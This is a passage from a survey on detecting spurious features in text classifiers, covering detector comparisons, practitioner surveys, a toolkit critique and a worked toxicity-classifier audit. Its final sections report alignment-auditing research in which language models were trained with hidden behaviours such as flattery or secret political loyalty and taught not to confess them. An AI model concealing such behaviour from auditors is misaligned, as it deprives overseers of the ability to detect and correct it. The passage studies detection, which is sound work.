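| Rules plus edits | Works: Ravuru and Srivastava | Works: Ravuru and Srivastava | Works: Ravuru and Srivastava |
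| Descriptions plus rewriting | Untested | Untested | Works: Wang and colleagues |

| Detector | Relational bias | Style bias | Concept bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting in the data | Works with a grammar: Friedman and colleagues | Untested | Fails with single words: Ravuru and Srivastava |
| Errors and weak models | Works if suspected: Sanh and colleagues | Untested | Works if suspected: Liu and colleagues |
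| Word highlights | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Influential examples | Works if suspected: Han and colleagues | Untested | Untested |
| Probes and concept vectors | Fails: Joshi and colleagues | Works if suspected: Fein and colleagues | Fails: Marmello |
| Sparse autoencoders | Untested | Works on the data: Jiang and colleagues | Works on the data: Jiang and colleagues |
| Rules plus edits | Works: Ravuru and Srivastava | Untested | Works for six of eight identities: Ravuru and Srivastava |
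| Descriptions plus rewriting | Works: He and colleagues | Works if suspected: Bharadwaj and colleagues | Works: Wang and colleagues |

Seventeen of the 48 cells are untested, and five of those are for style bias. Zhou and colleagues planted registers and author styles in texts to test classifiers, and other researchers could use the same texts to compare detectors for style bias. A parameter between 0 and 1 sets the strength of each planted shortcut.

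Methods marked "works" in the same column aren't necessarily equally good, because the studies used different models and data. The evidence that influential examples can reveal relational bias is also weaker than the entry suggests, since Han and colleagues' result may only reflect the similarity between training pairs and HANS.

### What each detector can express

Much of the pattern follows from what a detector is able to report. Word highlights consist of one number per token. Overlap, however, is a property of the premise $P$ and the hypothesis $H$ together. Treating each as a set of words, one can write it as

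$$\text{overlap}(P,H)=\frac{|P\cap H|}{|H|}$$

Suppose classifier A adds a point towards entailment for every mention of a judge or a lawyer, and classifier B adds one for every noun that occurs in both sentences. The premise is "The judge saw the lawyer" and the hypothesis is "The lawyer saw the judge". Hiding any of the four nouns lowers the score in both classifiers, so LIME highlights the same four words. Telling the classifiers apart requires a second text. If the premise becomes "The banker saw the doctor", A still gives two points and B gives none.

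Influential examples avoid this limit because they are whole texts, so a reader can notice that the training pairs all share words. Lists of errors have the same advantage, but with both methods the reader has to work out what the texts have in common.

UNMASK's rules can easily express word overlap, which takes one line of Python, but not tone. A language model could judge how formal each text is, but it might not give the same answer every time. UNMASK needs consistent answers because it uses each rule to count the feature, check that an edit removed it and sort the training data. Because the rules can't express every feature, an empty result is ambiguous. When no rule survived for the instruction-following part of RewardBench2, Ravuru and Srivastava couldn't tell whether it had no spurious surface features or only ones their rules can't express.

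SAEs can capture tone and topic if they have latents for them, but a list of active latents omits word order and text length. Probes can capture any feature that people annotate. Free-form descriptions from a language model can capture the widest range of features, but only those the model detects.

### Whether anyone already suspects the bias

The ranking of detectors can reverse when a developer already suspects a particular bias. If they suspect that a classifier penalises formal reviews, the most direct test is to rewrite some reviews to change their formality and compare the scores. A probe can also show where the model encodes formality. Both methods require a suspected feature, whereas an SAE or a language model can at least produce a list of candidates when the developer has none. Peng and colleagues also use this distinction between testing known features and finding unknown ones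 to explain the mixed results of SAEs.

Some researchers combine the two stages. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) uses attributions to choose which parts of a text to alter in a robustness test. It notes that people still use attributions mostly for diagnosis after the fact. Here the highlights are treated as suspicions to test, so a false alarm adds only one more test. The method can't help with features that highlights can't show.

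### How often the feature occurs

A person who reads explanations for $n$ randomly chosen texts will see a feature that occurs in a share $p$ of them with probability

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

At least 12% of IMDB reviews contain a numerical rating, so someone who reads 20 random reviews has at least a 92% chance of seeing one. If an actor's name appears in 0.3% of reviews, reading 100 gives only a 26% chance of seeing it. Counting works better for rare features because a program can search the whole dataset. Testing a feature by editing the text then requires enough examples that contain it, and UNMASK had only 27 edited pairs for the MNLI feature with the highest odds ratio.

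Very common features cause a different problem for error-based methods, which need examples where the feature doesn't match the label. When capital letters matched the label in 99% of sentences, Singh's first model made only seven errors. Ravuru and Srivastava left Just Train Twice out of their CivilComments comparison because BERT's error rate of about 3% was too low for it. Liu and colleagues had used the method successfully on the same dataset, so whether it works probably depends on how long the first model trains.

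UNMASK also has a filter that can discard a rule if it holds for too large a share of a label's texts, because such a rule may define the label. This protects relevant features, but it could also hide a shortcut present in nearly every example.

### Whether the score counts misses or false alarms

In the test with hospital tags, guided backpropagation marked the tag best when the model relied on it. It also had the highest false-alarm score on all three datasets, so a developer worried about false alarms would rank it last. Ranking methods by the gap between their scores on models that relied on the tag and models that didn't gives another order. Guided backpropagation had the largest gap on knee X-rays and dog breeds, and was almost level with integrated gradients on hand X-rays.

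The difference matters because most candidate features are harmless. Suppose 5 of a classifier's 100 candidate features are shortcuts. One detector flags all 5 along with 20 harmless features, so 80% of its warnings are wrong. Another flags 3 of the shortcuts and 1 harmless feature, so it misses 2 shortcuts but only 25% of its warnings are wrong. The first detector is preferable if a quick edit can check each warning, and the second if a person has to investigate every one.

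Most tests on text measure only misses or only false alarms. Bastings and colleagues' test counts misses, while Wang and colleagues' final test of reward-model biases counts false alarms. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) recommend testing new attribution methods on data with a known right answer before anyone uses them. A test that measures both misses and false alarms would need two models, one with the shortcut and one without, tested on the same texts.

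## How practitioners choose a detector

Researchers have hardly studied how developers choose a detector for spurious features. They have studied how people choose among explanation methods, mostly attribution methods, and found that convenience and habit matter a lot, but they didn't ask about bias types in any of these studies.

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, surveyed 34 people who had used explanation methods in a recent project. About 71% worked in academia and 18% in industry. They could give several reasons for their choice:

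| Reason for choosing a method | Share |
|---|---|
| Easy to implement or well documented | 52.9% |
| Popular | 47.1% |
| Backed by rigorous research and testing | 29.4% |
| Easy for end users to work with | 23.5% |

Of the 34 people, 24 chose feature attribution, by far the most common method, and only three had traced predictions to training examples. Eight did not know which method to choose, and 15 did not know how to check an explanation's quality. Eight had never checked whether their explanations were correct, and five of those assumed they were because the explanations matched their expectations. This is a poor test for shortcuts, because developers often do not expect them.

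Three quarters of the respondents still said the methods had helped them moderately or significantly. But people can be satisfied with a tool they misunderstand. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes an earlier study in which many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP shows but used it to decide whether a model was ready for deployment.

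### When explanations disagree

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) starts from interviews with 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods for the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Most looked only at the top five to ten features. They considered two methods to disagree if they listed different features, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs.

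Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into measures. If $A_k$ and $B_k$ are the top $k$ features according to two methods, their feature agreement is

$$\frac{|A_k\cap B_k|}{k}$$

Rank agreement is stricter than feature agreement because it counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists. One study compared six explanation methods on an LSTM that sorts news texts into four topics, using each method's top 11 words, about a quarter of an average text. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. Feature agreement was higher, for example 0.61 between the gradient method and the gradient-times-input method.

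For comparison, two random lists of 11 words from a 44-word text would have an average feature agreement of 0.25 and an average rank agreement of 0.02. Rank agreement can be zero even when two lists share 10 of their 11 words. This happens if one method puts an extra word at the top and otherwise keeps the other's order, because every shared word moves down one place. The methods do disagree, but rank agreement exaggerates the disagreement for someone who only wants to know which words to test.

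In a separate online study, 25 researchers and practitioners compared pairs of explanations for a model that predicts criminal risk scores from seven features. When they saw a disagreement between the two explanations, they chose SHAP in 66.7% of the cases where it was an option and gradient times input in 7.0%. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or publication date, and another third how well the explanation fitted their intuition. Some participants preferred LIME and SHAP for tabular data.

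Krishna and colleagues report that 86% of responses about everyday work described arbitrary rules for resolving disagreements between explanations, or no way of resolving them. The figure comes from only 14 people, of whom seven had personal rules, five had no answer, and two suggested measuring how faithfully each explanation describes the model.

Choosing the more intuitive explanation is especially risky when looking for shortcuts. For example, one method might highlight "terrible" in a negative review while another highlights an actor's name. The name is worth testing as a possible shortcut, even though "terrible" looks like the more sensible explanation. The disagreement is useful because a developer can edit both words and see which one changes the prediction.

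Agreement between two methods is weaker evidence than it seems, since both can make the same mistake. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats the amount of agreement as something developers can adjust when they train a model.

### Whether explanations help people find faults

*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), which introduced LIME, reports the best-known positive result. The researchers trained a classifier on 20 pictures in which every wolf and no husky stood in snow, then showed its predictions to graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. More than a third trusted the classifier, and slightly fewer than half mentioned snow as a possible cue. After seeing LIME's explanations, almost all identified the snow. But many had already suspected it, so the study largely tested whether explanations help people confirm a suspicion, which is also where Adebayo and colleagues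 found them useful.

Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) ran a harder test on text in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*. Their 173 participants worked with classifiers that separate genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, a task on which people do little better than chance. Participants guessed the classifier's prediction for each review, then had three minutes to edit the review to flip that prediction without changing the experience described. They saw highlights on the practice reviews but not on the test reviews. The table shows the results for BERT, with about 25 people per row.

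| Explanation during practice | Predictions guessed correctly | Test predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 12.4% |
| LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 13.6% |
| Highlights from a linear student | 60.5% | 21.3% |
| The same, plus a list of 40 cue words | 55.7% | 31.6% |

Arora and colleagues trained a *linear student*, a simple word-based classifier, to imitate BERT's predictions on 13,700 other reviews. They gave one group of people a list of the classifier's 20 strongest words for each label. Only this group flipped significantly more test predictions than the group without explanations. No explanation made people significantly better at guessing what BERT would predict.

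A list probably helps because it describes the classifier's behaviour across many texts, whereas a highlight describes one prediction. *ExSum* (2022) points out that when people say a model relies on a spurious correlation, they mean it as a general claim, even if they inferred it from a few examples. In *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023), 36 of 46 participants said the information from LIME or SHAP was not enough to deal with a new example.

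In image experiments with 1,150 participants in total, *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) found that people predicted a classifier's decisions less accurately with uninformative explanations than with none.

### What a toolkit recommends

Because ease of use matters so much, a toolkit's instructions probably influence which detectors people run. ShortKit-ML (2026) is an open-source library for finding and reducing shortcuts. Its catalogue, *Detection Methods Overview*, lists 17 detection methods and six repairs, and warns that no single method can detect every type of shortcut. Most of the methods examine embeddings, which here means one vector per text or picture.

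A decision chart recommends methods according to the user's access and hardware:

| Situation | Recommended methods |
|---|---|
| No access to the model | Probes, statistical tests, geometric analysis |
| Access, but no graphics card | The same, plus hierarchical clustering |
| Access and a graphics card | All methods |

The chart leaves out whether the suspected feature is a word, a tone or the length of a text. None of the 17 methods counts words or rewrites texts, and several are for images. Even under "No access", the user needs embeddings. Someone who can only query a classifier could take embeddings from another model, but the results would then describe that model.

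Equalized odds, a method in the catalogue, is more suitable for query-only access. It compares error rates between groups, which requires only predictions, correct labels and group labels. The chart omits it from the "no access" branch.

ShortKit-ML also converts results into risk levels. In the overview, a probe accuracy below 60% is low risk, 60% to 80% is medium and above 80% is high. On the *Probe-based Detection* page, high risk starts at 70% and very high at 85%, so a probe with 75% accuracy is medium risk on one page and high risk on the other.

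Raw accuracy also depends on how common the group is. If 90% of comments don't mention a group, a probe that always answers "no mention" is right 90% of the time. The probe page offers a correction for this:

$$\text{corrected accuracy}=\frac{\text{accuracy}-\text{baseline}}{1-\text{baseline}}$$

The toolkit's sample report rates a probe accuracy of 94.2% as high risk. The corrected value would be 88% with two equally common groups and 42% with the 90% baseline. Neither page gives separate risk levels for corrected values.

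More seriously, the page treats high probe accuracy as a detected shortcut, when it only shows that the model encodes a feature and the model may not rely on it. ShortKit-ML would therefore give a very high risk rating even to the RoBERTa-large model that Joshi and colleagues retrained on data where word overlap no longer predicted the label. Similarly, a good toxicity classifier needs to recognise mentions of Muslims to identify attacks on them.

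The page's justification for the method is that a successful probe implies positive mutual information between embeddings and groups, $I(E;G)>0$. This is correct, but the expression does not include the classifier's prediction. The page's rough formula for accuracy, $\exp(I(E;G))$, cannot be right because mutual information is never negative, so the formula would always give at least 100%.

The limits for equalized odds are easier to defend, because they concern the classifier's mistakes. A gap in error rates between groups of more than 20 percentage points counts as high risk. The WILDS model's gap between harmless comments mentioning Christians and those mentioning Black people would just exceed that limit, but this doesn't establish what causes the gap.

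A risk label therefore needs an explanation of what was measured and which decision it can support. In *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, Deng, Singh and colleagues (2022) reached a related conclusion from interviews in which practitioners thought aloud as they worked. The paper recommends toolkits that better help people put fairness work in context and discuss it with colleagues.

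### The assumption behind each detector

Steinmann and colleagues argue that detectors depend on assumptions that papers rarely state. Explanation methods, for example, depend on explanations being able to reveal the shortcut. The table extends their argument to the other families of detectors. Most of the checks address failures seen in the experiments described earlier.

| Detector | Main assumption | How to check it |
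|---|---|---|
| Counting | The list of features includes the spurious one | Plant a feature of the suspected type in a copy of the data and run the count |
| Errors and weak models | The model learns the shortcut first, and the data contain exceptions | Track the number and type of errors after each epoch |
| Word highlights | Scores for separate words can describe the prediction | Compare deleting highlighted words with deleting random ones; fit an additive model |
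| Influential examples | Influence means more than resemblance | Compare them with examples retrieved by similarity alone |
| Probes and concept vectors | The probe captures the intended concept, and the model uses it | Balance the examples by label and length, then edit the feature |
| Sparse autoencoders | A latent exists for the feature and its name is accurate | Test the latent on paraphrases and translations |
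| Edits and rewriting | The edit changes only the feature and keeps the correct label | Add control edits and have people label a sample |
| Comparing groups' errors | The groups' texts are equally difficult and equally well labelled | Have new annotators label errors from each group |

The additive model in the third row comes from *InstaSHAP* (2025). Such a model gives each input feature its own contribution and adds them up:

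$$g(x)=b+\sum_i g_i(x_i)$$

If the additive model $g$ can match the original model's accuracy or reproduce its predictions, SHAP is generally trustworthy on that dataset. If it can't, the original model probably depends on combinations of features that separate scores don't describe. Arora and colleagues' linear student is an additive model, and it agreed with BERT on 88.2% of the reviews, so scores for single words describe most of that classifier's decisions. *InstaSHAP* warns that the gap between the additive model and the original is usually very large for language and images.

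A developer can also train two models, one with a planted shortcut and one without, and try most of these detectors on both.

### An audit with queries and training data

Suppose a news site rents a toxicity classifier from a company. The site can submit a comment and receive the probability that the comment is toxic. The site also has the labelled training comments, but nobody has recorded which groups they mention.

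Without access to the classifier's gradients or activations, the site can't use gradient highlights, influence functions, probes or sparse autoencoders on it. The site could train its own BERT on the comments and examine that model. But BERT and RoBERTa relied on different features after the same training on MNLI, so the site could only suspect that the original classifier relies on the features found this way.

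Practitioners who can't inspect a model's internals may lose less than it seems. In *Pando* (2026), AI agents tried to predict the yes-or-no decisions of 160 models. Agents that saw output from sparse autoencoders did about as well as those that saw only ten queries and answers. But the inputs were forms with fields such as a car's condition, so the result may not hold for ordinary prose.

Before the audit, the site should write down which features may legitimately affect the label, such as insults, and which should not, such as a mention of a religion alone. It should also decide how large an effect would matter, for example a change of 3 percentage points in the probability. The audit can then start with broad searches that take little work and move on to more demanding tests.

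1. **Count words and phrases in the training comments.** This needs no queries. A strong association justifies a closer look at the data and nothing more. The site shouldn't stop if it finds only insults, because Ravuru and Srivastava found only insults among the ten words with the highest PMI in CivilComments.
2. **Ask a language model for rules, and test them on separate halves of the data.** The search may miss some groups, as UNMASK missed male and female, so the site should add every group it has a duty to protect. A rule that passes is still only a correlation, but it now divides the comments into groups.
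3. **Compare false alarms on new comments.** The classifier may have memorised its training comments, so the site has people label fresh ones. Suppose it wrongly flags 40 of 1,000 harmless comments that mention no religion (4%) and 18 of 120 that do (15%). The z-statistic is about 5, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The site can now say that the classifier treats these comments worse, but the cause might be a more heated tone.
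4. **Train a linear student on the classifier's answers.** The site submits several thousand comments and fits a word-based model to the probabilities. It fits a second one to the human labels. A word with much more weight in the first is a good candidate for testing, even if no rule mentions it.
5. **Edit the texts.** This is the first step that can establish reliance, so every important candidate should reach it.
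6. **Search for style and topic.** UNMASK's rules can't express these, so the site asks a language model to describe differences between wrongly flagged and correctly accepted comments. Sparse autoencoders on another model can supply more candidates. Rewriting each comment twice, as in RATE, then tests whether a change of style alters the score.

For step 5, harmless comments are the easiest place to start. "My neighbours brought us soup" can become "My Muslim neighbours brought us soup", with "My elderly neighbours brought us soup" as a control. None of the three is toxic. If the first edit raises the predicted probability of toxicity by 9 points on average and the control raises it by 1, the 8-point difference is good evidence that the classifier relies on the religious term. Removing a group's name from an abusive comment is harder to interpret, because the name may be part of what makes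 the comment abusive.

The number of comments needed depends on how much the effect varies. To detect an average difference $\delta$ with 80% probability at the 5% significance level, the site needs about

$$n\approx(1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

comments, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the differences. With $\sigma=20$ points and $\delta=3$, that is about 350 comments, or 1,050 queries for the three versions. Testing many features requires a stricter significance level and more comments. So does a classifier that returns only a label, because most edits will then produce no visible change.

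LIME also needs only queries, but running 3,000 altered copies of a single comment would cost almost three times as much as this whole test. The site should use it only for a few false alarms that the other steps haven't explained.

### When to stop

If the edits show no meaningful effect, the site should check the confidence interval as well as the average. A 95% confidence interval from −1 to 2 points rules out an average effect of 3 points on this kind of comment. An interval from −4 to 8 points means the test was too small to rule out such an effect.

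A reasonable minimum is to test every protected group with enough comments, and to search for each bias type with at least one detector that can find it. Relational bias matters less here, because the classifier reads one comment at a time. The site can then draw a random sample of false alarms and check whether a confirmed feature or a genuine disagreement between annotators explains each one. If all $n$ are explained, the unexplained share of all false alarms is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence, or 3% for a sample of 100. The site would need a separate sample to check missed abuse. Neither sample can reveal a shortcut that has always given the right answer so far.

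The audit can end sooner if the decision is already clear. If the site has confirmed an 8-point effect for a religious term, considers it unacceptable and can't get the company to retrain the classifier, finding more biases won't change the decision to reject it. If the company supplies a new version, the site can reuse its list of candidates and edited comments but must rerun the queries.

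## Whether the choice of detector can be automated

Programs already do much of the detecting. UNMASK, by Ravuru and Srivastava, proposes and tests features with little human help, but it runs the same stages on every dataset. A program that automated the choice of detector would instead select UNMASK, a word count, a sparse autoencoder or another method based on the dataset and classifier.

### The algorithm selection problem

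Rice (1975), in *The Algorithm Selection Problem*, was the first to define this kind of decision formally. Bischl, Kerschke and colleagues (2015), in *ASlib*, restate it for a set of problem instances drawn from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$, a set of algorithms, and a measure $m(i,a)$ of how well algorithm $a$ does on instance $i$. The task is to find the rule $s$, which assigns an algorithm to each instance, that maximises

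$$\mathbb{E}_{i\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[m(i,s(i))\big]$$

For spurious features, an instance would be a dataset together with a classifier trained on it, and the algorithms would be detectors. A detector's score could be the number of shortcuts it finds, minus a penalty for false alarms and the resources needed to run it. The rule for choosing a detector can use only properties measurable in advance, such as text length, the number of examples, or whether the classifier takes one text or two as input.

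Automated selection works well in other fields. One example is choosing among SAT solvers, which are programs that check whether a logical formula can be made true. In one track of a 2014 competition, the best of 35 solvers handled 77% of the 300 formulas, but using the best solver for each formula would have raised this to 92%. Bischl and colleagues report that selectors trained on tables of how every solver did on many formulas can come close to a perfect choice.

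Training a selector to choose a detector would require a table in which each row has a classifier with known shortcuts and the results of every detector on it. Nobody seems to have built one for detectors of spurious features in text. The published comparisons cover a few detectors at a time, on different models and data, which is far too little to train on.

### What a selector could gain

An invented example shows how much a selector might be worth. Suppose there are many datasets with one bias each, of which 70% are word biases and 30% concept biases. Detector A is good at words and detector B at concepts:

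| Choice | Word biases found | Concept biases found | All biases found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 90% | 10% | 66% |
| Always B | 40% | 70% | 49% |
| Perfect selector | 90% | 70% | 84% |
| Both, if their misses are independent | 94% | 73% | 88% |

A selector that always picked the wrong detector would find $0.7\times 0.4+0.3\times 0.1=31\%$. If a selector is right with the same probability $p$ for both types, it beats always using A when

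$$0.84p+0.31(1-p)>0.66$$

which requires $p$ to be above 66%. Errors on word biases do more damage overall, because word biases are more common. A selector that recognises 60% of the concept biases has to misjudge fewer than about 31% of the word biases to be worth using.

Running both detectors finds at least as much bias as a perfect selector would, because it includes whichever detector the selector would have picked. This holds whether or not the detectors' misses are independent. Selection is therefore useful only when running both takes too many resources or raises too many false alarms.

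Running a detector often costs little. A full UNMASK run on MNLI cost less than $10. Checking the candidates can cost more, since the news site in the earlier example needed about 1,050 queries to test one suspected feature. At that rate, if B raises 40 false alarms, running it alongside A adds about 42,000 queries to dismiss them.

Bischl and colleagues also describe schedules, which run several algorithms in turn and can recover from a poor first choice. A developer could run A, test its candidates by editing texts, and run B only if the edits confirm none of them. In the example, this schedule also finds 88% of the biases and runs B on only 34% of the datasets.

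All these figures assume one bias per dataset, which is unrealistic. UNMASK's ten MNLI features, for example, include negation words, word overlap and hypothesis length. If every dataset had the same 70/30 mixture of biases, A would be the best single choice for all of them, and even a perfect selector would find only 66%. The schedule would also stop too early, after the first confirmed word bias. A selector can help only if datasets contain different biases and some measurable property reveals the difference.

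Nobody knows the type of a bias before finding it, but a selector can instead use properties of the classifier or dataset that tend to go with each type. For example, a classifier that reads one text at a time can't have learned word overlap between two inputs. If crowdworkers wrote texts to fit a given label, as they did for MNLI, their writing habits are a likely source of word bias.

Other clues require a short experiment. SAT selectors often run a solver briefly and use its progress as a clue. For text, a developer could train a linear student to imitate the classifier. A poor imitation would suggest that the classifier depends on more than individual words. But a linear student is also a way to find suspicious words, so running several such experiments to choose a detector already does much of the detecting. For this reason, Bischl and colleagues include the computation needed to measure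 these properties when they evaluate a selector.

### Fixed rules and quality scores

The simplest selector is a fixed rule, such as ShortKit-ML's decision chart. That chart is based only on access and hardware, and there seems to be no test of whether people who follow it find more shortcuts in text.

A more elaborate system is AutoXAI, which Cugny, Aligon and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Choose You?*, built to recommend explanation methods. The user first picks a question, such as "Why this prediction?", and a kind of explanation. AutoXAI discards the methods that don't fit, then searches for the best settings of each remaining method. It ranks the results by a weighted average of $c$ quality scores $q_j$, which it rescales to make them comparable:

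$$\frac{1}{c}\sum_{j=1}^{c}w_j\,q_j$$

One of its tests used a model that predicts the progression of diabetes from ten measurements per patient. The user in this scenario gave a weight of 1 to stability (similar patients get similar explanations), 2 to fidelity (the explanation predicts how the output changes when the input does) and 0.5 to brevity. These are four of the results:

| Method and features shown | Stability | Fidelity | Brevity | Weighted average |
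|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, 1 feature | 0.73 | 0.83 | 1.35 | 1.02 |
| LIME, 3 features | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 1.02 |
| LIME, 5 features | 0.68 | 1.07 | 0.14 | 0.96 |
| SHAP, 1 feature | 0.31 | −0.92 | 1.35 | −0.29 |

LIME with a single feature came first by a very small margin. This would be a bad recommendation for someone looking for shortcuts, because the explanation would never include a spurious feature with the second-largest effect. Without the brevity score, the order of the three LIME rows reverses.

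Cugny and colleagues also tried AutoXAI on 5,572 text messages, for a user who wanted to know what a spam filter's mistakes look like. AutoXAI chose among methods that pick representative messages, scoring each method on how well its messages covered the data, how much they differed from each other and how few there were. A good selection could help a reader notice a shortcut, but the experiment didn't test this.

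*PnPXAI* (2025), a later framework, also scores and tunes explanation methods automatically, leaving out criteria that require human judgement. Such scores could help choose settings such as the baseline for integrated gradients, which made a large difference in the planted-shortcut tests, but they are less useful for choosing between families of detectors. For example, if a classifier penalises long reviews, the program will still recommend the best available method for highlighting words, even though highlighting words can't show the effect of length.

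### Combining the results of several detectors

ShortKit-ML's default is to run several methods and combine what they report. ShortKit-ML's *ShortcutDetector API* offers five rules for this:

| Rule | How it sets the overall risk |
|---|---|
| Indicator count (the default) | Two or more warning signs mean high risk, one means moderate |
| Majority vote | Counts the methods that gave at least one warning sign |
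| Weighted risk | Gives more weight to stronger evidence, such as higher probe accuracy |
| Multi-attribute | Raises the risk if several attributes, such as race and age, each give a warning |
| Meta-classifier | A trained model turns the methods' outputs into a risk level |

Of these approaches, only the meta-classifier learns from data. A developer can train it on synthetic datasets with known shortcuts; otherwise it uses a hand-written formula. But it needs the detectors' outputs first, so it combines them rather than choosing which detector to use.

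Voting works badly when detectors specialize in different types of bias. Suppose three detectors each find 90% of a different bias type and 5% of the other types, independently of each other. For any given bias, at least one detector flags it 91% of the time, but two or more flag it only 9% of the time. A rule that requires two votes would therefore discard most of what the detectors find. A trained meta-classifier could learn to accept a lone warning when it comes from the right detector.

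Counting every warning, by contrast, can flag too many clean models. For production audits, ShortKit-ML recommends a set of eight methods. If each gave a false warning on 10% of clean models, independently, the default rule would rate 19% of clean models as high risk and another 38% as moderate. In practice, the errors are probably not independent, because several of the methods examine the same embeddings, so agreement among them would be weaker evidence of bias than agreement among independent methods.

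If the data has no group labels, the program uses the task labels instead. A probe then measures how well the embeddings predict the correct answer. Any good classifier's embeddings should predict it well, so a "high risk" result may only mean that the classifier works.

None of the five rules seems to have a published evaluation on text. ShortKIT-ML's benchmark data come from chest X-rays and photographs of faces.

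### Planting shortcuts to choose a detector

A developer can also test detectors on their own data, by extending the planted-shortcut protocol to every bias type:

1. Make several copies of the training data and plant one shortcut in each, for example a word, a length, a formal tone or the mention of a group.
2. Train the same kind of classifier on each copy, and on the original data.
3. Check that each classifier relies on its planted shortcut.
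4. Run all the affordable detectors, and record both the shortcuts they find and the false alarms they raise on the classifier without a planted shortcut.
5. Keep the detector that did best for each type.

Bastings and colleagues did much of this for word highlights, and argue that what researchers already know about text classifiers should guide the choice of shortcut. Nobody seems to have done it for all six bias types and several families of detectors. This would produce a list with one detector per type, since the developer can't learn from the test which types the original data contain.

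The third step is easy to skip, but skipping it can make a detector look worse than it is. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) planted five spurious correlations in sound recordings, and the classifiers learned only four of them as shortcuts. Without the third step, the fifth would have counted as a miss for the detector. The detector clearly identified three of the four learned shortcuts. For the other, the sound of wind, it reported only a "continuous sound". It raised no false alarms on models without shortcuts.

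Four shortcuts are also too few to rank detectors. A developer needs about 60 planted shortcuts per detector to distinguish one that finds 90% of shortcuts from one that finds 70%, with the usual 80% power at the 5% significance level. Testing every bias type this way would require training hundreds of classifiers, which is practical for BERT but not for a large language model.

How a bias is planted can matter as much as the choice of detector. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and Fornasiere (2026) used seven training methods to make 61 small language models show unwanted behaviours. How easily interpretability tools revealed a behaviour depended strongly on the training method, even after controlling for how strongly the model showed the behaviour. Mixing the examples into the model's normal training often made the behaviour harder to find than adding them afterwards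 did.

*How to train your model organism* (2026) found something similar when it retrained 80 of the models from *Pando* with a different method. Quality checks on the planted models gave different results, and these results correlated with how well the tools recovered the planted rules.

These experiments concern language models' behaviour, so the effect sizes may not carry over to text classifiers. But they suggest planting a shortcut in the original training data, where natural shortcuts arise, instead of adding it to a finished classifier. The planted feature should also be an ordinary word or style at a realistic frequency. The detector that works best on nonsense tokens that always determine the label may not work best on a word like "honestly" that appears in 60% of positive reviews.

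### Agents that choose their own tools

A language model could also choose the detector. Vlases and Morrison (2026), in *Addressing the Selection Problem in Explainable AI*, propose using one to read a user's question and pass it to a suitable explanation technique. They describe an example with four techniques for medical images, but leave it to future work to test whether this helps. A question such as "Does the classifier penalise formal language?" would be easy to pass to the right detector, but a developer would have to suspect that bias already to ask it.

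An agent can also choose its next tool based on what it has found. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an investigator with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools. In one example, the investigator used interpretability to form the hypothesis that a model recommends bottled water too often, then set out to check it. A separate agent that holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours.

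The most detailed evidence on tools comes from Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery and a secret political loyalty, in 56 language models, which they also trained not to confess to them. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model. The agent could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it also had one additional tool. It succeeded if one of its ten final guesses was right.

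| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and raw text completion | about 35% |
| Chat and text completion with automatically written prompts | 58.0% |
| Chat and summaries of conversations by another agent, Petri | 30.9% |
| Chat and steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The researchers assigned the additional tool, so the agent decided only whether and how to use it, and it often decided badly. In two thirds of the runs that offered raw text completion, the agent never used it. When a second language model wrote a varied set of prompts for the same tool, the success rate rose by more than 20 points.

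Extra tools could also make the agent worse at detecting some behaviours. With Petri's summaries, it detected a tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat alone. For a concern with animal welfare, it succeeded in 37 runs, compared with 60 for chat alone. Choosing the better condition for each behaviour would give a success rate of 79%, compared with about 60% for either condition on its own. The agent with the summaries could still chat, but it tended to follow up Petri's suggestions instead of exploring, and it missed behaviours that chat alone would have revealed. Running two detectors in separate audits and pooling the results is therefore a better way to get their combined benefit.

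The best tool also depended on how the researchers planted the behaviour. On the hardest group of models, 9 of the 12 additional tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may use their tools better.

Letting an agent design its own experiments doesn't necessarily improve its answers. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, had Claude Opus 4.1 explain what individual parts of language models do in six tasks. It did about equally well when it designed its own experiments, with an average of 14 tool calls per part, as when it received the output of all the tools at once and answered in a single pass. The comparison may be too crude to show a difference, because it scored the answers against published explanations. Some of these were doubtful, and the model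 seemed to have memorised at least one. An agent that chooses a detector for MNLI could likewise rely on what it has read about the dataset's negation and overlap biases.

None of these studies had an agent choose between detectors of spurious features in a text classifier. Their results on tool use are relevant, but they can't show whether an agent would do better than a fixed schedule.

### Natural biases and the missing answer key

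Most of these evaluations use planted behaviours, because the tester knows the right answer only when the behaviour was planted. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether tools that succeed on planted behaviours also help with natural ones. They had a language model search other models' responses for unexpected behaviour and then edit the prompts to find the cause.

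In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers' program renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in 1 of 30.

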